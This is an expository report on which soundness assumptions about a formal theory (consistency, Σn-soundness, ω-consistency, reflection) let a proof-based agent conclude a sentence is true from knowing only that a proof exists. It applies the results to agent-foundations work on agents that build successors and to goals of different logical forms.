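# What an agent may conclude from "a proof exists": soundness assumptions beyond consistency

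## What an agent knows when it knows a proof exists

A soundness assumption is the assumption that all the sentences a formal system proves, or all those of a particular kind, are true. Mathematicians seldom need to state one because they can usually read the proof. The assumption matters when someone knows only that a proof exists, perhaps because a colleague or a computer found it, or because it is too long to write down. To conclude that the sentence is true, that person must also believe something about the formal system as a whole.

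Logicians have studied such beliefs since 1931, when Kurt Gödel published his incompleteness theorems. Since 2013, researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised decision-makers, have also encountered them. Their agents act only on proofs, some of which come from a helper, the agent's later self, or a successor (an agent that another agent builds, or turns itself into, to pursue the same goal). To act on proofs it has not seen, such an agent must make strong enough assumptions about its formal system, but assumptions that are too strong may lead it to contradict itself or believe something false.

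### Theories and the coding of proofs

A theory, or formal system, is a set of axioms that a computer can list, together with the rules of first-order logic, the ordinary logic of "and", "not", "if", "every" and "some". A proof is a finite sequence of sentences in which each is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* stresses that this must all be mechanical, so that a program can decide whether any given finite sequence of sentences is a proof. But for the theories of interest here, no program can always decide whether a given sentence has a proof.

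The standard example is Peano arithmetic, or PA. Its axioms cover zero, adding one, addition and multiplication, as well as induction: if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. Induction is infinitely many axioms, one for each property that a formula can express, but checking whether a formula is one of them is routine. From here on, T is PA or a theory that contains it, such as ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory.

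PA is about numbers, not proofs, so Gödel gave every sentence, and every finite list of sentences, a code number, much as a computer stores text. Checking a proof then becomes a calculation. Prf_T(p, φ) means "the number p codes a proof in T of the sentence φ". As Schwarz's textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* explains, for any particular p, T proves Prf_T(p, φ) if p codes such a proof, and proves the negation if it does not. Prov_T(φ) is short for "there is some number p such that Prf_T(p, φ)".

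These two formulas correspond to different things an agent might know. An agent that holds a proof has a particular p. It can decode p and go through the lines, accepting each one because it accepts the axioms and the rules, until it reaches φ. It doesn't need a view about T as a whole. An agent that knows only Prov_T(φ) knows that some number codes a proof of φ in T, but it can't infer φ from this by logic alone.

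### Ordinary and nonstandard numbers

In this report, an arithmetical sentence is true if it holds for the ordinary natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, which logicians call the standard model. *Nonstandard Models of PA* (Gitman, 2012) defines a nonstandard model as any other structure that satisfies the axioms of PA. The nonstandard models that matter here contain every ordinary number plus extra "numbers" larger than all of them.

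To see why PA cannot rule these out, suppose we add to it a new name c and the axioms "c is not 0", "c is not 1", "c is not 2", and so on for every ordinary number. Any proof of a contradiction would be finite, so it would use only finitely many of the new axioms. But the ordinary numbers satisfy PA and any finite set of the new axioms if we let c be a number the set doesn't mention. So the full set of axioms is consistent, and by the completeness theorem some structure satisfies all of them. In that structure, c is none of the ordinary numbers.

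The sentence Prov_T(φ), "some number codes a proof of φ", can hold in a nonstandard model because one of the extra numbers fits the description. Nobody could print out a proof from such a code. T has no axiom that restricts "some number" to the ordinary ones, so even if T proves that a proof of φ exists, that doesn't guarantee that one does.

### Four kinds of sentence

How far an agent can trust a theorem depends a good deal on the theorem's logical form. Four forms cover most goals an agent might have. Each starts with one or two quantifiers ("some", "every"), followed by a condition that a computation can check, such as "the program has stopped by step n".

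| Kind | Form | Example | What watching the program can settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Σ1 | some n | The program halts. | If it halts, a long enough wait will show it. |
| Π1 | every n | The program never crashes. | A crash refutes it. No finite run confirms it. |
| Π2 | for every n some m | Every request eventually gets an answer. | Nothing. A request still waiting may get its answer tomorrow. |
| Σ2 | some n such that every m | From some time on, the program stays stable. | Nothing. A long calm can end, and the latest upset may be the last. |

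The negation of a Σ1 sentence is Π1, and the negation of a Π2 sentence is Σ2. Prov_T(φ) is Σ1 because a search through the candidate proofs halts exactly when one of them proves φ in T. Con(T), the consistency of T, is Π1 because it is the claim that every number fails to code a proof of 0 = 1 in T.

T proves every true Σ1 sentence. Suppose a program halts after 4,000 steps. A proof of this in T lists the machine's state at each step, coded as numbers, and checks by arithmetic that each state follows from the one before. The axioms for addition and multiplication are enough to work out any particular sum or product, and a clause such as "for every k up to 4,000" breaks up into finitely many cases. The same method works for any true Σ1 sentence, because some actual number n makes it true and checking n takes finitely many steps. None of this uses induction, so theories far weaker than PA can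 do it. But T may be unable to refute a false Σ1 sentence, such as the claim that a program halts when it in fact runs for ever.

Since Prov_T(φ) is Σ1, whenever T proves φ it also proves Prov_T(φ). *The Unprovability of Consistency* sets the converse for PA as an exercise, to be proved using the soundness of PA: if PA proves Prov_PA(φ), then PA proves φ. If PA's theorems are true and one of them states that a proof of φ exists, then such a proof exists. Someone who has not already granted that PA's theorems are true cannot use this argument. Even for someone who has, the argument establishes a fact about PA from outside PA and does not show that PA proves the conditional "if Prov_PA(φ), then φ".

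### Gödel's second theorem

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that if T is consistent and contains enough arithmetic (PA is more than enough), then T does not prove Con(T). When φ is 0 = 1, the conditional "if 0 = 1 is provable in T, then 0 = 1" is equivalent to Con(T), because T refutes 0 = 1. Such a T therefore cannot prove even this harmless-looking instance of the claim that whatever T proves is true. Löb's theorem later extended this result to every sentence that T does not prove.

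The theorem concerns only derivability in T. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it leaves open whether some other convincing argument can show that T is consistent, and for many theories one can. A proof of Con(T) inside T would be weak evidence anyway, since an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency.

The theorem also yields a cautionary example, which Schwarz's chapter gives as another exercise. Let PA* be PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent", that is, Prov_PA(0 = 1). If PA is consistent, so is PA*, because PA cannot refute the new axiom. But PA* then has a false theorem, that a proof of 0 = 1 exists in PA, and a search for that proof would go on forever. Since PA* contains PA, and anything follows from a contradiction, PA* also proves of every sentence that PA* proves it. An agent that reasoned in PA* and treated "provable" as good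 enough for "true" would therefore believe everything, even though its theory is consistent.

### The licensed agent

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, describes a machine that reasons in T and may perform a certain action only after it has verified a sentence A. To speed things up, the machine builds an assistant that also reasons in T and reports whenever it has proved something the machine can use. The assistant then reports that it has proved A.

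The machine is not allowed to act, even though Weaver assumes it knows for certain that the assistant reasons in T, without bugs or lies. It has learned only Prov_T(A), and it needs A itself before it can act. The best it can do is get the proof from the assistant and check every line, although, as Weaver remarks, it already knows the check will succeed.

Having to do the same work twice seems like only a nuisance. Weaver's next case is worse, because no assistant has a finished proof to hand over. The machine itself finds a short proof that A is provable, perhaps even a procedure that provably generates the proof of A, but the proof of A is astronomically long. The machine knows that it could prove A, but it cannot act on that knowledge without a computation that it has no hope of finishing.

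Weaver mentions that both cases can be handled by programming the machine so that Prov_T(A) licenses whatever A licenses. The machine can then act, but whoever wrote that rule has still gone from "provable" to "true" and needs a reason to think the step is safe.

### The agent that builds a successor

In a 2013 paper, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described an agent that can't ask to see the proof, as a machine hesitant to act on its helper's report could. Yudkowsky announced the paper in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. They use "tiling" for agents that approve the construction of agents much like themselves, with the same goal, so that the pattern repeats. The parent agent has a goal G and will take an action only if it can prove that the action either achieves G or leaves the world undisturbed. One available action is to build a successor that follows the same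 rule.

No real agent runs on proofs, but Yudkowsky studies agents that do because errors add up. A method with an independent one-in-a-thousand risk of disaster at each self-modification has about a 63% chance of disaster over a thousand of them. Proofs have no such risk per step, provided that the axioms are true. He concedes that first-order logic fits most real environments badly and that the model is far from a realistic AI. He compares the work to figuring out how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power before trying to build a machine that plays well with a limited amount. One commenter on the announcement objected that, with so many possible designs for an AI, work on any single one will probably turn out to be irrelevant. Yudkowsky answered that a formal model, even a wrong one, lets people state exactly what it cannot do. More than a decade later, *Understanding Trust*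 (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) still starts from the proof-based agents, though its own results concern agents that maximise expected utility.

Suppose the parent wants to prove that building the successor is acceptable. Let Safe(b) mean "if the successor does b, then G is achieved or the world is left undisturbed". For simplicity, assume the successor makes only one choice, which may be to do nothing.

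1. The successor does b only if it has found a proof in T of Safe(b). The parent can establish this by reading the successor's code.
2. So, for every action b, if the successor does b, then Prov_T(Safe(b)).
3. **For every action b, if Prov_T(Safe(b)), then Safe(b).**
4. So, for every action b, if the successor does b, then Safe(b).
5. So, for every action b, if the successor does b, then G is achieved or the world is left undisturbed.
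6. If the successor does nothing, the world is left undisturbed.
7. Whatever the successor chooses, then, building it achieves G or leaves the world undisturbed.

The parent's rule requires line 7. Lines 1 and 6 are facts about the successor's design and its surroundings. Lines 2, 4, 5 and 7 follow logically from the lines above them. Line 3 is the step from Prov_T(φ) to φ, and nothing in the list supports it.

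The parent cannot avoid line 3 by checking the successor's proofs, because the successor has not found them yet. It also cannot work out in advance which action the successor will choose and check only that one. If it could, there would be little point in building a successor, which is supposed to notice things the parent would miss. So the parent has to reason about all the successor's possible actions at once, and line 3 has to hold for all of them.

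Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, reach the same point with expected utility in place of G. Their agent has a fallback policy, such as doing nothing, and a clever component that it does not fully trust. That component may propose an action along with a proof in T that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. The agent checks the proof, and if the proof is faulty it falls back. Its designers can see that this arrangement never does worse than the fallback, because they believe that T's theorems are true. Now the agent considers installing a new version of itself, built the same way and reasoning in a theory T′, and wants to give the designers' argument on its own account, inside T. It needs three things. One is an account of how the utility of the rewrite depends on what the new version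 goes on to do, and another is that the new fallback is at least as good as the old one. Both of those concern the environment. The third concerns only logic. For every formula φ(n), T has to prove:

for every n, if Prov_T′(φ(n)), then φ(n).

When T′ is T, this is line 3 extended from safety claims to every formula. The designers could accept it because they reasoned outside T and were free to trust T. The agent reasons inside T, and when φ(n) is 0 = 1, the formula is Con(T), which T does not prove if it is consistent.

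But the parent may not need that much. Line 3 concerns only sentences of the form Safe(b), and the goal determines what kind of sentences those are. Fallenstein and Soares mention an agent that wants a certain button pressed at some time, which is a Σ1 goal, and the requirement that an AI not destroy the world at any time, which is Π1. What must an agent assume about T before it may pass from Prov_T(φ) to φ, for the sentences φ that its goal involves?

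## The soundness assumptions and how they differ

The weakest assumption the agent could make about T is that T is consistent, and the strongest is that T is sound, meaning that every arithmetical sentence T proves is true. Soundness would be enough for any goal, but an agent that assumes more than it needs has more ways to be wrong. Logicians have defined several assumptions in between, which differ in which of T's theorems the agent can take to be true.

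### Consistency and Σ1-soundness

T is consistent if it proves no contradiction. If T contains basic arithmetic, it is consistent exactly when every Π1 sentence it proves is true. Suppose T proves that a program never crashes, which is a Π1 sentence, but the program in fact crashes at step 900. T proves every true Σ1 sentence, so it also proves that the program crashes, and T is inconsistent. Conversely, an inconsistent T proves everything, including false Π1 sentences.

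Consistency does not guarantee that a theory's Σ1 theorems are true. The earlier example was PA* (PA + "PA is inconsistent"), which wrongly proves that a search for a contradiction in PA will halt. PA* also correctly proves that the search has not halted by step 1,000 or 1,000,000. These correct theorems do not contradict the false one, because the search could still halt at a later step.

To rule out such theories, the agent can assume that T is Σ1-sound, meaning that every Σ1 theorem of T is true. Then every program that T proves to halt does halt. A Σ1-sound theory is also consistent, since an inconsistent one proves that every program halts.

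### n-consistency

The same idea extends to sentences with more quantifiers. In *Descending Sequences in Reflection Hierarchies*, Łełyk and Walsh (2025) call a theory T n-consistent if T is consistent with every true Πn sentence. They note that this is equivalent to T being Σn-sound (every Σn theorem of T is true) and to T being Π(n+1)-sound.

- **From n-consistency to Σn-soundness.** Suppose T proves a false Σn sentence. Its negation is a true Πn sentence, and adding that to T produces a contradiction.
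- **From Σn-soundness to n-consistency.** Suppose adding a true Πn sentence π to T produces a contradiction. Then T proves "not π", which is a false Σn sentence.
- **From Σn-soundness to Π(n+1)-soundness.** Suppose T proves "for every k, σ(k)", where σ(k) is Σn. Then T proves σ(0), σ(1), σ(2) and so on. Each of these is true by Σn-soundness, so the general statement is true.
- **From Π(n+1)-soundness to Σn-soundness.** A Σn sentence becomes a Π(n+1) sentence if we put an idle "for every k" in front of it.

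So an agent that assumes Σ1-soundness can also conclude that T's Π2 theorems are true, without a further assumption. For example, if it trusts T's proofs that programs halt, and T proves that every request eventually gets an answer, it can conclude that every request does.

### Learning true facts

An agent may add what it learns to its axioms. Adding true Σ1 sentences makes no difference, because T already proves them. Adding a true Π1 sentence, however, can make a merely consistent theory inconsistent. Suppose an agent reasons in PA*, which is consistent, and its designers correctly tell it that PA is consistent. Adding this as an axiom makes the agent's theory inconsistent, because PA* proves that PA is inconsistent.

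This can't happen to a 1-consistent (that is, Σ1-sound) theory. Boolos (1985), in *1-Consistency and the Diamond*, proves the equivalence for sentences added to PA, by much the same argument as above. Adding many true Π1 sentences can't make such a theory inconsistent either, because any contradiction would use only finitely many of them, and their conjunction is equivalent to a single Π1 sentence.

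A 1-consistent theory is also consistent with every true Σ2 sentence. More generally, Łełyk and Walsh show that an n-consistent theory is consistent with every true Σ(n+1) sentence. If "there is a k such that π(k)" is true, with π(k) a Πn formula, then π(k) is true for some actual number k. The theory is consistent with that instance, and the instance implies the whole sentence, so the theory is consistent with the whole sentence too.

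However, adding a true Π2 sentence to a 1-consistent theory can make it inconsistent. One example is PA + "PA is not Σ1-sound", which belongs to a family of theories that *Doubly partially conservative sentences* (Kogure and Kurahashi, 2025) uses to separate notions of this kind. Here and below, we assume that PA is sound. The added axiom is then false, and its negation is a true Π2 sentence: for every proof in PA that a program halts, there is a step at which the program halts. An agent that reasoned in this theory and learned that sentence could derive a contradiction.

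Yet the theory is Σ1-sound. If it were not, it would refute some true Π1 sentence π, so PA + π would prove that PA is Σ1-sound. PA + π would then prove that "not π" is a false Σ1 sentence, that PA therefore does not prove "not π", and hence that PA + π is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, PA + π would be inconsistent, which is impossible because its axioms are all true.

### ω-consistency

In 1931 Gödel used a different assumption, ω-consistency. A theory T is ω-inconsistent if, for some arithmetical formula φ, it proves each of φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on, and also proves that some number fails φ. Otherwise T is ω-consistent. An ω-inconsistent theory can still be consistent, because any one proof uses only finitely many of these instances of φ. In a nonstandard model of such a theory, the number that fails φ is an extra element beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on.

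Salehi (2022), in *On Gödel's "Much Weaker" Assumption*, gives a natural example of an ω-inconsistent theory, which has an axiom that denies an instance of induction. According to the axiom, 0 has a certain property and n + 1 has it whenever n does, but some number lacks it. The theory is ω-inconsistent because it proves that each particular number has the property and also that some number lacks it.

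A sound theory is ω-consistent, since if it proves φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on, these are all true, and it cannot also prove that some number fails φ. In the other direction, Salehi shows that every Π3 theorem of an ω-consistent theory is true. Suppose T proves a false sentence "for every x there is some y such that ρ(x, y)", where ρ is Π1. Then there is an actual number k for which ρ(k, 0), ρ(k, 1), ρ(k, 2) and so on are all false. Their negations are true Σ1 sentences, so T proves them all. But T also proves that some y satisfies ρ(k, y), so it is ω-inconsistent.

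By the equivalences above, an ω-consistent theory is Σ2-sound, but it need not be Σ3-sound, let alone Σ10-sound.

### Very sound but ω-inconsistent

Let IΣn be PA with induction limited to Σn formulas, where n is at least 1. IΣn is weaker than PA but has enough arithmetic for everything here. IΣ(n+1) is stronger than IΣn, and we can express it with a single axiom A that is an instance of induction. The theory IΣn + "not A", also written IΣn + ¬IΣ(n+1), denies this instance, so it is ω-inconsistent by Salehi's argument.

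Even so, its Σ(n+2) theorems are true. The proof uses a theorem by Daniel Leivant and Hiroakira Ono, quoted in Kolmakov's *Local reflection, definable elements and 1-provability* (2019). The theorem concerns elementary arithmetic, a theory with very little induction. Adding the principle that all Σ(n+2) theorems of elementary arithmetic are true to that theory gives exactly IΣ(n+1).

1. Suppose IΣn + "not A" proves a false Σ(n+2) sentence. Then it is inconsistent with some true Π(n+2) sentence π, which means that IΣn + π proves A.
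2. So IΣn + π proves everything that IΣ(n+1) proves, including that the Σ(n+2) theorems of elementary arithmetic are true.
3. If IΣn + π were inconsistent, elementary arithmetic would prove that π and the axioms of IΣn are not all true. That is a Σ(n+2) sentence, because a single Π(n+2) axiom can express IΣn. By line 2 it would be true. But IΣn + π has π and those axioms as theorems.
4. So IΣn + π proves its own consistency. Its axioms are true, so it is consistent, and Gödel's second theorem says that this is impossible.

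Taking n = 1 gives a Σ3-sound theory that is ω-inconsistent, and larger n gives ω-inconsistent theories that are sound up to any level we choose. These theories contradict PA, but some extensions of PA are ω-inconsistent too, such as PA + "PA is not Σ1-sound". For each actual number k, PA proves "if k codes a proof in PA that some program halts, that program halts", because PA can check whether k codes such a proof, and if it does, PA also proves that the program halts. The added axiom, however, implies that the quoted statement fails for some k. Replacing Σ1 with Σn gives an ω-inconsistent extension of PA that is Σn-sound, for any n.

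### ω-consistent but wrong about a Σ3 sentence

The converse also fails, because PA + "PA is ω-inconsistent" is ω-consistent even though its added axiom is false. Salehi traces the first published proof that ω-consistency is weaker than soundness to a 1955 review by Georg Kreisel. The proof uses a self-referential sentence κ, which PA proves equivalent to "PA + κ is ω-inconsistent".

If κ were true, PA + κ would be sound and therefore ω-consistent, but the truth of κ would also mean that PA + κ is ω-inconsistent. So κ is false, and PA + κ is therefore an ω-consistent theory with a false axiom. Salehi then shows that PA proves κ equivalent to "PA is ω-inconsistent", so adding either sentence to PA gives the same theory.

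We can see what kind of sentence κ is by writing out "PA is ω-inconsistent", which means that there is a formula φ such that PA proves that some number fails φ and, for every n, there is a proof in PA of φ(n). The pattern "some, every, some" makes this a Σ3 sentence, the simplest kind of false sentence that an ω-consistent theory can prove.

In a 1994 newsgroup thread, Bill Taylor asked whether the ω-consistency of ZFC would guarantee that everything ZFC proves about the integers is true. Oliver (1994) answered no in *Consistency is a piddling condition*, because ZFC "could" be ω-consistent and still prove its own ω-inconsistency.

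The table collects the examples, with PA itself for comparison.

| Theory | Consistent | Σ1-sound | Σ2-sound | Σ3-sound | ω-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA + "PA is inconsistent" | yes | no | no | no | no |
| PA + "PA is not Σ1-sound" | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| IΣ1 + ¬IΣ2 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| PA + "PA is ω-inconsistent" | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| PA | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

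Consistency, Σ1-soundness, Σ2-soundness and so on are successively stronger assumptions, and soundness is stronger than all of them. ω-consistency follows from soundness and implies Σ2-soundness, but it has no fixed place in this order, because for n ≥ 3 it neither implies Σn-soundness nor follows from it.

Three of the theories in the table are built the same way. Each consists of PA plus the axiom that PA lacks some property, and the resulting theory has that property. This works because Gödel's second theorem holds for the stronger properties as well as for consistency. Boolos shows that consistency, 1-consistency and ω-consistency obey the same laws of propositional modal logic, even though the statements expressing them increase in complexity (Π1, Π2 and Π3 respectively).

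The term "n-consistency" needs care in older papers. As Kogure and Kurahashi explain, Kreisel's n-consistency is a restricted form of ω-consistency. A theory T is n-consistent in this sense if there is no Σn formula φ such that T proves that some number satisfies φ but also refutes each of φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on. For n = 1 and n = 2, this is equivalent to Σn-soundness. For n ≥ 3 it is weaker, because PA + "PA is ω-inconsistent" meets Kreisel's condition for every n but is not Σ3-sound.

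### Smoryński's characterisation

Craig Smoryński found an exact description of ω-consistency in terms of soundness. Let RFN(T) be the schema "for every n, if Prov_T(φ(n)), then φ(n)", with one axiom for each formula φ. This is what the agent of Fallenstein and Soares needed to prove about its successor's theory. Smoryński's result is that, for a theory T in the language of arithmetic,

T is ω-consistent if and only if T + RFN(T) is Σ2-sound.

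Equivalently, T + RFN(T) is consistent with every true Π2 sentence. Kogure and Kurahashi give a proof for Kreisel's n-consistency, and the same argument works for ω-consistency as a whole.

Suppose first that T + RFN(T) is Σ2-sound, and that T proves that some number fails φ. By the schema, if a number n fails φ, then T does not prove φ(n). So T + RFN(T) proves that there is an n such that no number codes a proof of φ(n) in T. This sentence is Σ2, so it is true, and there is at least one sentence among φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on that T does not prove.

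For the other direction, suppose T is ω-consistent and T + RFN(T) proves a Σ2 sentence "some x satisfies ρ(x)", where ρ is Π1. The proof uses finitely many axioms from the schema, for formulas ψ1, ..., ψm. So T alone proves that either some x satisfies ρ or one of those axioms fails, which means that there are numbers w, z and x such that either ρ(x) holds or w codes a proof in T of some false ψi(z). Because T is ω-consistent, it cannot refute this for every actual choice of w, z and x. But T always refutes the part about w and z, since if w codes a proof of ψi(z), then T proves ψi(z). So there is an actual number x for which T does not refute ρ(x). The negation of ρ(x) is Σ1, so T would prove it if it were true. Hence ρ(x) is true.

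Π2 is the right class of true sentences here. Π3 would be too demanding, because PA + "PA is ω-inconsistent" is ω-consistent but contradicts the true Π3 sentence "PA is ω-consistent". Π1 would be too lenient. For example, let ψ be a sentence that PA proves equivalent to "PA + ψ, with its own reflection schema added, is not Σ1-sound". By the same reasoning as for κ, ψ is false. So PA + ψ with its schema is Σ1-sound and therefore consistent with every true Π1 sentence. But ψ is a false Σ2 theorem of PA + ψ, so PA + ψ is not ω-consistent.

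If T is ω-consistent, an agent can add to T the reflection schema, which says that whatever T proves is true, and then add any number of true Π2 sentences without reaching a contradiction. This is a stronger guarantee than Σ2-soundness gives, because a Σ2-sound theory can become inconsistent as soon as the agent adds the reflection schema. PA + "PA is not Σ2-sound" is an example.

### Why Gödel assumed ω-consistency, and how Rosser avoided it

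Gödel's proof of his first incompleteness theorem contains a small version of the agent's problem. The proof uses a sentence G that T proves equivalent to "T does not prove G", and it has two halves.

1. If T proved G, it would prove Prov_T(G), because it proves all true Σ1 sentences. But by the equivalence it would also prove "not Prov_T(G)". So a consistent T does not prove G.
2. If T refuted G, it would prove Prov_T(G), although by the first half there is no proof of G. It would also prove, for each of 0, 1, 2 and so on, that this number does not code a proof of G. So an ω-consistent T does not refute G.

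The second half needs more than consistency, because a consistent theory can prove "a proof of G exists" when there is none. PA*, for example, refutes its own Gödel sentence, since it proves of every sentence that PA* proves it.

In the informal introduction to his paper, Gödel assumed that everything provable is true. For the full proof, he wanted to replace this with an assumption that was "purely formal and much weaker". ω-consistency is purely formal because it concerns only what T proves. Salehi points out that Gödel never showed why it was much weaker than soundness, and suggests that he may have had definability in mind. Arithmetic can express the ω-consistency of T but cannot define truth for all of its own sentences.

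Gödel needed less than ω-consistency. Boolos reports that Kreisel, who introduced 1-consistency, observed that it is enough. It is enough because Prov_T(G) is a Σ1 sentence, and a Σ1-sound theory does not prove false Σ1 sentences. Kolmakov notes that modern statements of the theorem often assume Σ1-soundness for this reason. On the last page of his paper, Gödel remarked that an even weaker assumption is sufficient, namely that T + Con(T) is consistent. This assumption is also necessary, because T proves that G is equivalent to Con(T), and so refutes one exactly when it refutes the other.

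The same condition determines whether we can trust sentences like G. An unprovable sentence is true if it is in fact equivalent to its own unprovability, but Lajevardi and Salehi (2016), in *On Arithmetical Truth of the Self-Referential Sentences*, show that it can be false if the equivalence holds only inside T. For example, PA* refutes each false Π1 sentence and also proves that the sentence is provable in PA*, so it proves the sentence equivalent to its own unprovability. For any theory T containing PA, they show that all Π1 sentences that T proves equivalent to their own unprovability are true if and only if T + Con(T) is consistent.

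In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser showed that these extra assumptions are all unnecessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the improved theorem as follows: any consistent formal system with a certain amount of elementary arithmetic is incomplete. Rosser used a different sentence, R, which T proves equivalent to "for every proof of R there is a refutation of R with a smaller code number".

Suppose T is consistent and proves R, by a proof with code p. Then no number smaller than p codes a refutation of R, and T proves this because there are only finitely many candidates to check. So T proves that R has a proof with no smaller refutation, which is the negation of R, and T is inconsistent. Now suppose instead that T refutes R, by a refutation with code q. Then no number up to q codes a proof of R, and T proves this in the same way. So T proves that any proof of R has a code above q, and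 hence that the refutation coded by q is smaller. This is what R states, so T proves both R and its negation, which again contradicts its consistency.

Rosser's proof replaces the unlimited search for a proof with a finite check, so it never has to pass from "T proves that a proof exists" to "a proof exists". That does not help an agent whose helper reports only Prov_T(φ), because the agent needs to know whether φ is true and cannot choose a more convenient sentence, as Rosser could.

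### Is ω-consistency worth having?

Smoryński, who gave the neatest characterisation of ω-consistency, thought the notion was pointless. In his 1985 book *Self-Reference and Modal Logic*, he counted Gödel's introduction of this "semantic notion" as a weakness of the original work, though he admitted that many proof theorists take it seriously.

Salehi objects mainly to the word "semantic", which he takes to suggest that a theory is ω-consistent when it has the right kind of model. He proves that there is no class of structures such that the ω-consistent theories are exactly those with a model in the class. Suppose there were. Then PA + κ, being ω-consistent, would have a model M in the class. The set of all sentences true in M would also be an ω-consistent theory, and it would settle every arithmetical sentence. But Daniel Isaacson showed that the only ω-consistent theory that does this is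 the set of all true sentences. So κ would be true, but it is false. Salehi concedes the main charge, accepting that the notion may be pointless and that we could do without it, though he mentions that logicians as prominent as Leon Henkin studied and generalised it.

His paper also shows that if T is ω-consistent, then for any sentence, at least one of the sentence and its negation can be added to T without losing ω-consistency. But an agent that keeps adding axioms this way can still lose ω-consistency in the limit. Suppose it starts from PA + κ and goes through all the sentences of arithmetic, each time adding the sentence or its negation so that the theory stays ω-consistent. The limit theory would settle every sentence and contain the false κ, so by Isaacson's result it would be ω-inconsistent. If every stage is Σn-sound, however, the limit is too, because a proof of a false Σn sentence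 uses only finitely many axioms and would already be available at some stage.

For the agent's original purpose, Smoryński seems to be right. ω-consistency lets the agent infer φ from Prov_T(φ) when φ is Σ2 or Π3. Σ2-soundness allows the same inference and is a weaker assumption. If φ is Σ3, ω-consistency is not enough, and the agent has to assume Σ3-soundness.

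## Matching the assumption to the goal

To choose an assumption, the agent translates the sentence it wants to rely on into the language of arithmetic, with all the quantifiers in front, and counts the quantifiers. Several of the same kind in a row count as one, so "for every user and every day" is a single "every". If the first quantifier is "every", the agent leaves it out of the count, because Σn-soundness also covers Π(n+1) theorems. If the count is k, the agent needs to assume Σk-soundness, or only consistency if k is 0.

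| Form | Example of a goal | Assumption about T |
|---|---|---|
| bounded | The button gets pressed within an hour. | consistency |
| Π1 | The world is never destroyed. | consistency |
| Σ1 | The button gets pressed at some time. | Σ1-soundness |
| Π2 | Every request gets an answer. | Σ1-soundness |
| Σ2 | From some time on, the program stays stable. | 2-consistency (Σ2-soundness) |
| Π3 | For every user, the service works without faults from some time on. | 2-consistency (Σ2-soundness) |

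Each assumption is the weakest that covers all goals of its form, though a particular goal may need less.

### Goals with "never"

*An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* (Fallenstein, 2013) considers agents with goals such as "do not destroy the world". Let φ be the sentence "for every time t, the world is not destroyed before t", and suppose an agent learns that T proves φ. If φ were false, the world would be destroyed before some actual time t. A finite computation can check this, so T would also prove that the world is destroyed before t, which contradicts φ and makes T inconsistent, as in the earlier example of the program that crashes. So if T is consistent, φ is true.

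The agent can give this argument within its own theory. Apart from T's consistency, the argument uses only the fact that T proves every true Σ1 sentence. PA can prove this fact, and according to Kolmakov even elementary arithmetic can. So for each Π1 sentence φ, PA proves that if T is consistent and proves φ, then φ.

David Hilbert relied on this inference in the 1920s, when he hoped to justify the infinite methods of modern mathematics by elementary reasoning about numbers. *A mathematical commitment without computational strength* (Freund, 2020) explains that Hilbert wanted more from a consistency proof than freedom from contradiction. If elementary reasoning could prove that T is consistent, it could also prove every Π1 theorem of T. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem ruled out the consistency proof, but it did not affect the step from consistency to the truth of Π1 theorems.

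### Goals with "eventually"

The argument no longer works if the goal is that a button gets pressed at some time. When this goal fails, nobody ever presses the button, which is a Π1 fact that T may be unable to prove. Suppose a computer searches for a contradiction in PA and presses the button if it finds one. The consistent theory PA + "PA is inconsistent" proves that the computer will press the button, but the computer never does. An agent that assumes Σ1-soundness excludes such theories, and it can then also rely on proofs that every request gets an answer.

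Σ1-soundness is not enough for goals that must hold from some time on. Suppose a machine runs, one after another, all the programs that PA proves to halt. Each time a program halts, the machine changes the colour of a lamp and starts the next program. Since PA is sound, all the programs halt, and the lamp keeps changing for ever. But the theory PA + "PA is not Σ1-sound" proves that one of the programs runs for ever, so it also proves that the lamp eventually stays the same colour. This theory is Σ1-sound, yet its conclusion about the lamp is false, so an agent needs Σ2-soundness to trust a proof that such a goal is met.

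### Getting the sentence right

An agent that classifies a sentence correctly can still choose the wrong assumption if the sentence doesn't express its goal. Leaving out a deadline can change which assumption the agent needs. "The button gets pressed within an hour" is a bounded sentence, which T can settle by checking finitely many cases, so consistency is enough. Without the deadline, the agent needs Σ1-soundness. Similarly, removing the deadline from "every request gets an answer within ten minutes" changes it from Π1 to Π2. An agent that trusts only T's consistency should therefore ask its helper to prove a version with a deadline, even a very distant one.

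However, the deadline must be a definite number. Suppose the agent wants someone to press the button before a certain program halts. This could mean "for every t, if the program halts at step t, the button gets pressed before t". That sentence is Π1, so consistency is enough to trust a proof of it, but it is also true if the program runs forever and nobody presses the button. It could also mean "the program halts at some step t, and the button gets pressed before t", which is Σ1, so consistency is not enough. An agent that treats the halting time as if it were a number like 3,600 will miss this difference. If its theory is PA + "PA is inconsistent" and the program searches for a contradiction in PA, the agent will expect the program to halt, although it never does.

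"The world is never destroyed" is Π1 only if a computation can check whether the world is still intact at time t. Fallenstein mentions one case where this is possible, a computable world in which only a limited amount of computation can happen before t. But suppose by "destroyed" the agent means "damaged beyond repair". Someone might repair the damage at any later time, so no computation that stops at t can determine whether it is permanent. The goal is now "for every instance of damage, there is a time at which someone repairs it". This is Π2, like the goal about requests, so consistency alone no longer guarantees that the goal is true if it is proved.

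The agent's conclusion also has to include the action, so it takes the form "if the successor does b, then G". Fallenstein points out that this is Π1 for a Π1 goal G, provided that "the successor does b" is a bounded condition. It is still Π1 if the condition is "the successor touches the switch at some time". But if the condition is "the successor never touches the switch", the sentence means "the successor touches the switch at some time, or G", which combines a "some" claim with an "every" claim. The agent can write this with "every" first, which makes it Π2, and Σ1-soundness is then enough. If it puts "some" first instead, the sentence is Σ2 and the agent would assume more than it needs.

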